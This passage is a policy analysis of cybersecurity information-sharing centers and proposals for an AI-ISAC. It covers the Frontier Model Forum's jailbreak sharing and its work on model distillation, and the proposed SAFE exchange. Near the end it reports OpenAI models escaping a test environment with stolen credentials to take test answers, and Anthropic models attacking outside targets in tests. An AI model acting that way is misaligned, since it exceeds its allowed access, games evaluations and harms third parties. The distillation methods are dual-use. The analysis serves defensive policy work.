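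The often-quoted $10 million covers only the March cuts to the centers' funding, which CISA described as less than half of what it paid CIS. About $27 million more was due to expire in September, according to CBN. If both figures refer to the same budget year, the total was around $37 million.

The new fees depend on a member's budget. The Center for Internet Security's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services* lists a fee of at most $1,495 for members that spend less than $25 million a year and $29,995 for those that spend over $1 billion. Small public bodies that cannot afford the fee can ask for a free first year. A state can also buy membership for every public body within its borders. This costs $175,000 for a state with fewer than a million people and $850,000 for one with between 15 and 25 million.

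### Who stayed

When its federal funding ended, the MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories. By mid-June 2026 it had 5,618, a loss of about 70 percent, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). The remaining members were 21 states, two territories, roughly 2,700 local bodies that had joined individually and 2,895 that belonged through their state's membership.

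Most of the loss seems to have come with the switch to fees. In February 2026, Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026) counted 24 states and territories that had paid in some form or were about to, plus around 3,000 individual organizations. These numbers changed little over the next four months.

The 5,618 is a better guide to how many organizations take part than CIS's larger figure. CIS wrote that paid memberships now cover close to 28,000 organizations, above the old peak of about 19,000, but that number includes every public body that could use its state's membership, whether or not it has signed up. Government Technology's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model* counts more than 6,000 of these potential members in Texas alone.

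John Gilligan, the head of CIS, called it a "huge success" to have kept almost half of the states at such short notice. States left for different reasons. Washington State had a budget deficit, and its departure removed nearly 500 local bodies from the center's threat sharing. Kentucky reviewed its own security programs and concluded that membership was not worth the money, which suggests that tight budgets do not explain the whole decline. Some of the 18,574 members must have valued the free service too little to pay anything for it.

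The MS-ISAC still collects information from about 400,000 protected computers and nearly 1,100 network sensors, and Cybersecurity Dive describes the declines in these sources as slight. The declines would presumably be larger if the center had lost 70 percent of its active contributors. Timing may partly explain why they are small, since thousands of local bodies had neither canceled nor paid by June 2026, and CIS had only just begun to remove them, starting with those that made little use of its services. Gilligan said the quality of the threat information was as good as before. He has an interest in saying so, but his claim is consistent with the slight declines.

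The loss matters most to members that shared little information but relied heavily on the center's warnings. A town with one part-time IT employee may never have sent the MS-ISAC a report, but it could still act on a warning to block a particular address. Of the center's 1,592 members in the lowest fee tier, 254 receive a discount or pay nothing, and CIS has not promised how long this will last. Insurers also consider membership when they price cyber insurance, so a town that leaves may pay higher premiums. CISA says it provides local governments with timely intelligence and free tools, but a Cybersecurity Dive article implies that many state and local officials told its reporters they no longer know how far they can rely on the agency.

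Election offices now have to buy MS-ISAC membership to keep their benefits. Paul Lux, who runs elections in Okaloosa County, Florida, said about 500 had signed up by late 2025. He told Governing that finding even an extra $1,000 was "nearly impossible" for some jurisdictions, and that he was encouraging them to sign up anyway and argue about the money later.

The service also became slower. The online situation room ran on a platform that DHS had provided under the agreement, so it closed when the agreement ended. In the November 2025 elections, EI-ISAC sent reports every two hours instead. For the first time, Maine, which held a statewide referendum that year, had no national room to join. A two-hour delay is harmless for a general briefing, but it might have been too long for the warning about malicious websites that Maine received in 2024. Gilligan said the government continued to send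 CIS its own threat information, which was one of the center's main sources.

More members could leave. The first 18-month memberships began in late June 2025 and start to expire at the end of December 2026. The deal Texas bought lasted through November. Under a bill that Senator Mark Warner has drafted, the government would have to pay for the MS-ISAC again.

### The models side by side

| | FS-ISAC | IT-ISAC | EI-ISAC and MS-ISAC |
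|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1999 | 2000 | EI-ISAC 2018, MS-ISAC 2003 |
| Legal form | Business league | Business league | Parts of a nonprofit, CIS |
| Governance | Top five of nine tiers elect the board | Gold members have guaranteed board seats; all members elect one director | An executive committee guides the MS-ISAC |
| Members | Over 5,000 financial firms and associations, in more than 75 countries | Private companies, roughly 60 to 500 judging by dues | Public bodies; MS-ISAC had 18,574 before fees and 5,618 in June 2026 |
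| Annual fee | Rises with the firm's size | $3,000, $8,000 or $25,000 | None until 2025; now up to $1,495 for small bodies, $29,995 for the largest |
| Yearly money | $50.9 million in revenue (2024) | $1.7 million in revenue (2024) | $43.0 million in federal funds (2023–24) |
| Staff | 113 employees | None; a management company runs it | CIS employees |
| Federal grants | None in 2024 | None in 2024 | Main source until September 30, 2025 |
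| What members get | Anonymous alerts, analysis, threat calls | Indicators, attacker playbooks, interest groups | Alerts, analysis, help with incidents, some security tools |
| Government's part | Regulators kept out of the channels; liaisons at CISA and in the UK | Agencies cannot join but exchange information | Public bodies are the members; CISA supervised the work until 2025 |

### Applying the models to AI

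FS-ISAC shows that an industry can fund a large center itself and exclude its regulators from the discussions. But banks had more reason to join than AI companies would, because financial regulators encourage the firms they supervise to share information, and AI developers have no comparable supervisor. FS-ISAC can also spread its costs over thousands of firms, so losing one does little harm. The few frontier AI developers could afford a center of this size, but if one left, the others would lose much of the budget and the information.

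Its voting system would also cause problems in a center with mixed membership. If the AI-ISAC gave votes only to its largest members, the developers would probably control the board and set the priorities for water utilities and hospitals. A utility might want a plain warning as soon as a model proves easy to manipulate, while the model's developer might prefer to wait until it has a fix.

IT-ISAC is the closest match in membership, since competing technology companies have belonged to it for 25 years. Its small budget suggests that an AI center could begin cheaply, perhaps as an interest group within an existing organization, as the voting machine companies did. But IT-ISAC's members mostly exchange information about outside attackers. A software company loses little when it tells a competitor about a phishing email that both are likely to receive. An AI developer that reports a new jailbreak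 reveals a weakness in its own product, which a competitor could mention to customers or try out. IT-ISAC's record is therefore good evidence that AI developers would share information about intrusions, but much weaker evidence that they would share information about model vulnerabilities.

Some of the election center's members could not pay, and small utilities, unlike frontier developers, have the same problem. A free AI-ISAC could sign up thousands of infrastructure operators quickly, as the MS-ISAC did with local governments. If it later introduced fees, many operators would probably leave, and the MS-ISAC's experience suggests that the poorest would be among the first. That experience does not show whether AI developers would stay, because the fee would be trivial for them and their decision would depend on trust.

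DHS's role as sponsor is more troubling for both groups. The department let its agreement with CIS expire about ten weeks after the Action Plan appeared. An AI company would have reason to ask how long DHS would support the new center, and who would own the platform and the years of collected reports if that support ended.

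## The case for a new center led by DHS

Supporters of the Action Plan's design point out that the companies that build AI have no critical infrastructure sector of their own, so no sector center serves them and no federal agency is responsible for them. Yet every sector uses their models, and a flaw in one popular model could affect every sector at once. AI developers and infrastructure operators also have few ways to warn each other. Supporters argue that without one official center, companies and agencies will create several competing ones. They see DHS as the natural host because it already works with infrastructure operators in many sectors.

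Hardly anyone has argued for all of this. Most of the people cited in support of the AI-ISAC want only part of it, and some have never mentioned an ISAC.

### Who has asked for what

Anthropic made its request after discovering in mid-September 2025 that hackers were using its model Claude to try to break into roughly 30 organizations, including foreign governments and global companies. Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic believes the Chinese Communist Party sponsored the group. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, testified before two House subcommittees that December, as recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He said the company had banned the accounts, notified the affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It had also taken steps to pass technical indicators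 to partners, including other frontier developers with which it has threat-sharing agreements.

Graham told the lawmakers that this was not enough, and that developers and the government needed "stronger channels", like those in critical infrastructure sectors, for sharing signs of misuse. When Representative Josh Brecheen asked what Homeland Security could do better, Graham said "we need good and quick and sensitive channels" for reporting unfamiliar kinds of attack to the government and across the industry. He also wanted information to be shared before an attack, including what the latest models can do. In a later written answer, he urged Congress to "establish formal channels modeled on existing critical infrastructure information-sharing mechanisms".

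ISACs are the best-known mechanisms of that kind, so Graham would probably welcome one for AI. But he did not ask for one or say who should run the channels. He came closest to endorsing DHS when Representative Dale Strong asked what DHS and CISA should do first if resources were short, and he ranked sharing channels first. Strong's question assumed a role for DHS, so the answer shows only that Graham would accept one. Axios' *Congress wakes up to AI cyber threat* (2025) reported that all four companies at the hearing called for better sharing with federal agencies. The subcommittee chairman, Andy Ogles, responded by suggesting a working group with industry, a much lighter arrangement than an ISAC.

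The clearest endorsement of the AI-ISAC itself comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025), Egan, Michaels and Withers call the AI-ISAC a useful first step and urge DHS to set it up quickly, with clear governance and funding. The plan's reference to "critical infrastructure sectors" left unclear whether AI companies would be members, and their main amendment is to include them. They expect leading developers to be among the first to notice an AI incident, but these companies often know little about the sensitivities of infrastructure and have limited experience with government. A shared center would let both sides get to know each other before an emergency.

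However, Egan and colleagues recommend making CAISI, in the Commerce Department, the government's lead agency for AI risks. DHS would then be responsible for the center, while Commerce would be responsible for its hardest technical questions. This arrangement could work, and the Action Plan already has CAISI collaborate on the center. But taken together, their recommendations support DHS less strongly than the ISAC recommendation does alone.

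Two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, also welcomed the center in reactions the institute published when the plan came out. Both described it as a center for critical infrastructure. One of them, Shaun Ee, hoped that early attention to security would keep AI from repeating the history of traditional software, whose makers put features ahead of security for years.

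A third, larger proposal came in August 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* called on the President to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The sector would include frontier models, data centers, specialized chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. The nonprofit wants better information sharing, but its recommendations do not include an ISAC or name an agency to lead the sector. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the paper, told Johnson at CyberScoop that CISA made the most sense as the lead because of its legal mission, its experience managing eight other sectors and its background in problems that cross them. Unlike Graham, who wants formal channels but has not said who should lead them, she has a lead agency in mind but no particular kind of sharing body.

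### Whether developers lack a home

The government formally recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and AI is not one of them. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that data centers also lack a designation, so no federal agency is responsible for coordinating with the industry or leading the national response when someone attacks them.

The gap is narrower in practice. Some AI developers already belong to other centers, especially large technology companies that sold software or cloud services long before they sold AI models. AI models are also software, which the information technology (IT) sector covers. Matt Hayden, the former DHS official, told Johnson that he expects the government to treat frontier models as critical infrastructure one day, possibly through an existing sector. He said that ANCHOR-CI, the new DHS council, gives CISA's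 director the authority to add individual companies to existing sectors. If he is right, CISA could add a frontier developer to the IT sector without waiting for the President to create a new sector.

The gap is widest for companies that build AI and little else, such as Anthropic. At the hearing, Brecheen asked Graham which part of DHS deserved thanks for working with the company, and Graham could not name one, though he runs a research team and may not handle those contacts. Anthropic has agreements with competitors and can work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but companies like it may lack a regular connection to the people who run hospitals and power grids.

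Designating AI as a sector would not automatically create an ISAC, and somebody would still have to organize one. There are more ISACs than sectors, and the space industry has an ISAC although the government has declined to make space a sector. Under the Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal, designation would give AI a lead agency, duties to report incidents under a 2022 law, and intelligence assessments that the government would share with companies where the law allows. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, warned that the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how they function, so being in a sector guarantees little.

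Designation would not make a center unnecessary either. It would improve the flow of warnings from government to companies, because designated industries can receive threat intelligence tailored to them, often for free, but it would do less for sharing between companies. Compulsory reports might also miss the kind of case that Graham described. The 2022 law is about incidents that a company suffers itself, whereas these attackers used Anthropic's product to break into other organizations, not into Anthropic. A developer that sees such misuse would still need a voluntary way to warn people.

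The designation may never come. In 2024 the Biden administration renewed the list of sectors without adding space or the bioeconomy, which CISA had proposed for evaluation. Officials said space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not unique enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI is different because no existing regulator covers its risks and because threats such as the theft of model weights have no parallel elsewhere. This answers the bioeconomy objection well but is less convincing against the space objection, because the nonprofit's own case rests on how deeply AI is embedded in every other sector.

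An AI-ISAC avoids this dispute, since DHS could help set one up without first settling whether AI is a sector.

### One model in every sector

The argument from shared models depends on how concentrated AI development is. A handful of companies build the models that many other products run on, and the training data for those models overlaps substantially. NIST has warned of an "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organizations rely on the same model and so may fail in the same way at the same time.

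Americans for Responsible Innovation gives an example of how far one compromise can spread. In July 2025, an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, an extension that helps programmers write code. The compromised extension had 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error. A successful attack could have reached every industry, since programmers work in all of them.

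The example proves less about AI than it seems to, because the attacker tampered with ordinary software that happened to contain an AI tool, and Amazon could issue a routine security update for it. Operating systems and cloud services are also common to all sectors, and the government has not created an ISAC for each of them. It relies instead on the makers' notices, CISA's alerts and the existing centers.

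A better argument is that users may not be able to tell from a model's behavior that someone has corrupted it, because the same model may answer the same question differently on different days. One hospital that gets a strange answer will probably treat it as an ordinary mistake. If a bank, a water utility and two other hospitals report the same strange answer in the same week, it begins to look like an attack. Only a center that receives reports from several sectors would notice this pattern, which is an advantage over the existing system. But the center would need members willing to report strange answers that may turn out to be harmless, and analysts who understand models well enough to interpret the reports. CAISI and the developers are more likely than DHS to have such analysts.

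At the December 2025 hearing, Google's Royal Hansen drew nearly the opposite conclusion from AI's spread. He praised the existing sector ISACs and said they would matter more as AI operates "more at the human layer than at the technical layer". He meant that the risks in health care differ from those in energy even when the technology is the same. A hospital that learns of a manipulated model must know which clinical decisions to check, and other hospitals can help with that better than an AI company.

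Hansen's point and the case for a cross-sector center are compatible if the AI-ISAC serves mainly as a hub. It could collect reports from the sector centers, compare them and send back warnings, which each sector center would adapt for its members. Such a hub would be smaller than a center that tried to enroll every company that uses AI.

### One channel or several

Graham's testimony is some of the best evidence that developers and infrastructure operators need a common channel. He repeatedly asked the government to identify the infrastructure that most needs protection, so that AI companies could help defend it. A developer may have a model that can find dangerous software flaws but not know which pipeline operator or water system to offer it to first, and the operators may not know what the next model will let attackers do.

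Six months before the Action Plan, though, CISA already had a channel that partly met this need, at least on paper. Its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative brings together federal agencies, technology companies and infrastructure owners to plan for serious cyber threats. According to Egan and colleagues, it held an exercise on AI incidents in June 2024 with companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, and a second in September. CISA used the results in a January 2025 playbook on how companies can voluntarily share information about AI security with the agency.

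Supporters can fairly answer that two exercises and a playbook are not a warning service. An ISAC would have permanent analysts, a membership list and rules on who may see what. Egan and colleagues want the exercises to continue alongside the new center. But DHS could expand the collaborative instead of opening an ISAC, and the argument about a missing channel is not a reason to prefer either option.

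If Cybersecurity Dive understood Andersen's February remarks correctly, the wish to prevent competing groups comes from inside CISA. The reasoning is sound, though limited. Each new member makes a center more useful to the others, and a small utility cannot follow four streams of warnings. If a developer reports an abused account to one body and a hospital reports a break-in to another, neither body may spot the connection.

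This argument was stronger in July 2025 than it is now. Since then the Treasury has set up the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, and a private organization in Florida has taken the AI-ISAC name. A DHS center that opened in 2027 would have to work alongside existing bodies and might simply add one more. Official status would not make it the only center, because joining an ISAC is normally voluntary and companies that distrust the government's center could still form their own.

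Relying on one center is also risky, as election officials found when theirs lost its federal funding. A second center would have been very useful that year, although it would have been wasteful in normal years.

### Whether CISA is too weak to lead

Supporters of DHS leadership can reasonably argue that CISA need not run the center itself, so the loss of more than a quarter of CISA's staff does not rule DHS out. Egan and colleagues describe ISACs as "typically private sector–led but enabled by government policy". A nonprofit could hire the analysts and keep the warning desk open, as the Center for Internet Security did for state and local governments. DHS would bring the parties together, supply government intelligence and perhaps cover some of the costs. This would require a small team at CISA rather than a new division.

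DHS also has legal advantages that staff cuts do not remove. An opening statement at a June 2026 House hearing called CISA the lead civilian agency for the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Egan and colleagues note that two laws protect proprietary information that companies share with DHS from public disclosure and from use by regulators. One of them, the 2015 sharing law, is close to expiring. While the protections last, they are a reason for DHS to support the center even if a nonprofit operates it.

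But private management solves only part of the problem. A nonprofit with enough money can recruit analysts, but it cannot produce the government's own intelligence. It would also still depend on CISA employees who know the companies and can judge which warnings matter, and the agency has lost some of those people.

The reply also weakens the claim that DHS must lead. If a private body does the daily work, the Commerce Department or the Treasury could sponsor it instead, and Johnson notes that both have played more prominent roles in AI policy under Trump. Maksimov would answer that CISA is the agency equipped to coordinate across all the others. That describes CISA's legal role well, but an agency also needs enough influence to make other departments cooperate.

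Private management would not protect the center from losing its sponsor either. The elections center had the structure that supporters recommend and still lost its sponsor. An AI-ISAC would be safer if Congress committed money for several years or if frontier developers paid most of the costs, though developers who paid would probably expect to lead the center.

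## The case for using channels that already exist

Two industry groups have urged the government to build on the channels that companies already use. IT-ISAC, the information technology center, did so in 2025 in response to the Action Plan, and the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that six large AI developers support, did so before Congress in June 2026. Neither is neutral, because an AI-ISAC would compete with both for companies' attention and perhaps their money. They also partly disagree, since IT-ISAC thinks the ordinary security centers can handle AI threats, while the Forum set up its own channel because it thought some of those threats needed a separate one.

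### AI as one tool among many

According to IT-ISAC, AI is only one of many tools attackers use. Others include phishing, custom malware and "living off the land" (attacking a victim with software already on their computers), and none of these has its own ISAC. Members need someone to rank all the threats together, which a center devoted to AI would be badly placed to do. It could tell a hospital that criminals were using a model to write better phishing emails, but not whether to deal with those emails before fixing an outdated server.

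IT-ISAC also says that nothing now prevents the government from sharing what it knows about AI threats. Agencies already have trusted ways to send sensitive intelligence to the ISACs, which send related information back and exchange it with each other through their National Council. Each center can then adapt a warning to its own sector. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) shared such information without a new center when they published a joint advisory about Chinese companies that were copying American AI models. They marked it TLP:CLEAR so that anyone could pass it on. However, a public advisory is the easiest kind of sharing, and this one described campaigns that had begun by late 2024.

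Existing centers such as IT-ISAC are well suited to dealing with attacks that use AI, because even when an AI developer holds the best evidence, it can send them the useful part. When Anthropic caught hackers using Claude in September 2025, IT-ISAC and its counterparts could have circulated the technical indicators much as they do any others, if Anthropic was willing to supply them.

The argument is weaker for attacks on models. IT-ISAC read the Action Plan as proposing a center for "AI-driven threats", but the plan's own examples were poisoned training data and inputs that make a model err. The comparison with phishing doesn't hold for those attacks, because AI is the target and ISACs serve groups of targets. Banks have a center because thieves attack them, whatever the method, and AI developers could ask for one for the same reason.

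IT-ISAC could reply that models are software and that its members include software companies. It could open an interest group for model developers, as it did for voting machine makers. But the group would need specialists, and the relevant developers would have to join. If someone poisoned a dataset that several developers had used, analysts would have to find out which models were trained on it and whether their behavior had changed. Only the developers could tell them, and it is unclear how many frontier developers take part in IT-ISAC's discussions of AI.

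### What the Forum told Congress

Frontier developers take part in the Frontier Model Forum, whose executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to a House homeland security subcommittee on June 4, 2026. In his written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), he advised lawmakers to make existing channels better at handling information about frontier models "rather than creating entirely new channels". He argued that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective. The existing channels he listed were the voluntary arrangements that many developers have with the government, including with CAISI, the Forum's own sharing agreement, and the established ISACs and sector councils. His advice counts against creating an AI-ISAC, though he did not mention the proposal and said he would not lobby for specific policies.

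The Forum's history supports his point about speed. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing information about AI risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* dates the resulting agreement to March 28, 2025, about twenty months after the launch. If a few willing companies needed that long, DHS would probably need longer to bring together developers, utilities and hospitals.

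But an existing channel is faster only for the people it already reaches, and the Forum's members include no small and poorly funded operators in water, energy, health care or local government. Meserole told the subcommittee that AI-assisted attacks would hit these operators especially hard. Attackers may once have thought such targets weren't worth the effort, but automation is changing that.

Another part of Meserole's testimony can support either side. He argued that the hacking skills of the newest models had followed a trend visible for nearly two years and should have surprised nobody. Yet he said policymakers' awareness of the trend was relatively low. The Forum's agreement was more than a year old by then, though it covered only companies. He concluded that the government should strengthen the existing channels, but a supporter of the AI-ISAC could as easily conclude that officials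 needed a channel of their own. Anthropic, a Forum member, had told Congress six months earlier that its threat-sharing agreements with other developers were not enough.

### What the six companies agreed to share

The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. For tax purposes it is a business league, like FS-ISAC and IT-ISAC. All six companies signed the voluntary sharing agreement after the Forum spent about a year working out with their experts and lawyers what it should cover.

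The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. A threat report might identify a suspected attacker, describe a route of attack or contain threat indicators. Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

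The capabilities category has no obvious counterpart in the finance and IT centers. A bank has little reason to warn other banks that its product has become dangerous. But if an AI developer finds that its new model can plan a serious cyberattack, its competitors' next models may soon be able to do the same, and a warning could give those companies time to prepare safeguards.

The agreement deliberately covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks. An ordinary phishing email to Microsoft's staff would not qualify. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that a defined set of risks lets the Forum bring together the teams building fixes for those risks, and that these teams are more likely to keep taking part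 if the information they receive is useful.

Before the agreement, the Forum had tried sharing information on a small scale. Anthropic was publishing several jailbreaks, and OpenAI was publishing reports on how attackers used its models. The Forum arranged for researchers at the other companies to hear the main lessons.

Under the agreement, a company that discovers a new jailbreak can send the method and examples to the other members through the Forum's confidential system. Those members can test the method on their own models and, if it works, either train the models to refuse such requests or adjust their monitoring to catch them. Nobody outside the six companies receives the report. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements also protect the companies' intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law.

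The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including evaluating models, improving safeguards, planning for incidents and fixing weaknesses in a company's own systems. All must serve safety or security. For instance, recipients may use a report to generate artificial training data that closes a known safety gap. They presumably may not use it to make a model more capable, or to tell customers that a competitor's model is easy to break.

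These limits address one of the main reasons a developer might keep quiet, the fear that a competitor might exploit the report. But they are harder to enforce than a ban on leaking, because one company cannot see how another trains its models. The Forum's public descriptions are also much less detailed than FS-ISAC's rules. They don't mention a penalty for misuse, a deadline for passing on a report or an option to report anonymously, though anonymity would be difficult in a group of six.

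### Results after a year

The Frontier Model Forum's progress update of February 16, 2026, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this information had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, meaning requests about biology or hacking that could come from a researcher or an attacker.

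The mention of jailbreak collections is surprising because IT-ISAC's record gave little reason to expect competitors to reveal weaknesses in their own products. At least some of the six have done so, or have passed on jailbreaks they found elsewhere.

The update gives no numbers and describes no particular case. In May the Frontier Model Forum went a little further, saying that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" across its members, but again gave no example. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a jailbreak would help people use it. But the Forum could publish how many reports members sent, how many companies contributed and how long a typical fix took. These figures would not help attackers, and without them outsiders cannot tell how active the exchange is.

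In February the Forum also announced plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and to build channels to governments where needed. By May it was still working on the expansion and exploring what it could appropriately share with government.

### Sharing on adversarial distillation

The best-documented use of the Forum's channel concerns adversarial distillation, the copying of a model through its outputs. Distillation is a normal technique that developers often use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the adversarial kind as a safety problem because the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. For example, a copy that is good at coding may help with a cyberattack that the original would refuse to support.

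The copiers especially want a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers usually hide most of this text from users. To get it, a copier may ask the model to show its working on hard science problems, improve flawed reasoning, or grade other models' answers and explain its criteria. The copier then collects the results in bulk and trains a new model on them.

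Each of these requests can be innocent. A student may want to see the working, and a software company may want an explanation of a grade. Distillation is therefore hard to detect from individual requests, and developers have to look for patterns across many accounts. Copiers make those patterns harder to find by spreading their requests over several providers. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, they also buy access through resellers that hide who the customer is. A developer that sees only its own traffic may miss a campaign that would be obvious if several developers shared what they saw.

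Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies, all members of the Forum, had begun exchanging information through it to detect distillation that violated their terms. The agreement's definition of threats, which covers unauthorized access to models, is broad enough to include such distillation.

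In their September advisory, the three agencies said that six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Tokens are the small units of text that models process. The agencies urged American companies to compare activity across model developers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to many models.

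The Forum can cover only some of this. Its members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which build models and run large cloud platforms, but not the developer of Grok or the independent resellers. A copier that split its requests between Grok and a reseller might leave few traces that the Forum's members could match.

It is unclear how much the sharing has helped. On September 30, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had stopped an organized attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The earliest activity it had found dated from the first week of July, three months after Bloomberg's report. New campaigns continued despite the sharing, but it may have helped companies catch them sooner.

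Distillation is also an unusually easy subject for competitors to share information about. They all lose money when someone copies their models, and a company can report an attempt without admitting an embarrassing flaw. Their cooperation on distillation is therefore weak evidence that they would be as open about a break-in or a dangerous mistake.

Competitors who share information about which customers to cut off could worry about antitrust law, even if their reasons are good. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) describes a proposed bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security. Better legal guidance would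 help the existing channels, and a new center would need it just as much.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum argued that people often confuse information sharing with incident reporting and incident response, and so design channels that suit none of them. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among participants, usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority of an event that meets set criteria, generally because a law or agreement requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing and recovering from the damage, which the affected developer normally leads.

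A 2026 incident at OpenAI illustrates the difference between response, reporting, and sharing. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The models had used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cutting off the models' access and securing the servers would be response. Notifying a regulator would be reporting. Sharing would mean OpenAI telling Anthropic and Google how the models had escaped so that they could check their own test environments.

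The Frontier Model Forum wants the three kept apart mainly to protect sharing. If telling other companies about a problem creates a legal duty to report it, companies will tell each other less. The Forum recommends voluntary channels for near misses and early warning signs, and precise definitions of the incidents that companies must report. It also warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports, and that an authority that receives reports may still lack the staff to act on them. The Forum presented the same ideas at a NIST workshop on May 14.

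This advice suits the Forum's members, who would have to file any mandatory reports. It also matches FS-ISAC's practice of keeping bank supervisors out of its channels. It implies that DHS should decide early whether it wants the AI-ISAC to be a place for companies to warn one another or to report to the government.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On August 4, 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, another group of companies, the Open Secure AI Alliance, proposed a channel for incidents of that kind. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect confidential reports of security incidents involving AI, look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. The alliance had launched only on July 27, and NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes its purpose as building and sharing open tools for AI security.

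SAFE would mostly deal with AI agents, which are models that can use software and take actions on their own. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the draft terms would require members to report when an AI system enters or exploits someone else's computers without permission, or breaches confidential information. Members would also have to report a system that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorized. A developer could not excuse itself by saying the model had believed it was in a simulation, because under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable."

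Members would also have to report some near misses and keep the evidence, including the instructions an agent received, the tools it used and the permissions it held. Justin Boitano, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, compared these records to an aircraft's flight recorder. He said SAFE was modeled on NASA's system for reporting aviation safety problems.

Near misses may be the most useful reports. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news, although other companies running similar agents need to know about it. He also said that the usual system for software flaws fits such cases badly. That system relies on a patch and an identifying number for each flaw, but there may be nothing to patch when a model misuses access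 it should never have had.

The draft includes a timetable. Axios gives most of the deadlines, and Cybersecurity Dive adds the 72-hour limit for telling customers.

| Time limit | What a member would have to do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organizations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first, confidential report |
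| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where legal, security and investigative limits allow |
| 90 days | Give an update on the fix |

In the Forum's terms, SAFE would be a hybrid. Companies would join voluntarily and learn from each other's reports, as in information sharing, but they would have to report defined events by a deadline. The reports would go to an industry body, where government agencies could be only "non-controlling observers". The staged timetable partly addresses the Forum's concern about rushed reports, because a company would have time to investigate before publishing anything.

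The alliance is much broader than the Forum, with more than 120 member organizations by August 4. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting of SAFE, and the members also include Intel, Visa, Capital One and BlackRock. Amazon, a Forum member, joined on August 4, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. But SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. Anthropic and OpenAI had just disclosed the incidents that would be most useful for SAFE to study. Anthropic announced on July 31 that three of its own models had attacked outside targets during tests, and the victims of the OpenAI incident included Hugging Face.

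SAFE also lacks formal legal protection for companies that report damaging details about themselves. In the proposal's first week, before anyone had to report a failure, Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share.

The proposal is still at an early stage. The draft was released as a request for comments, hosted by the nonprofit Linux Foundation. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed the request as current. SAFE is not known to have begun taking reports.

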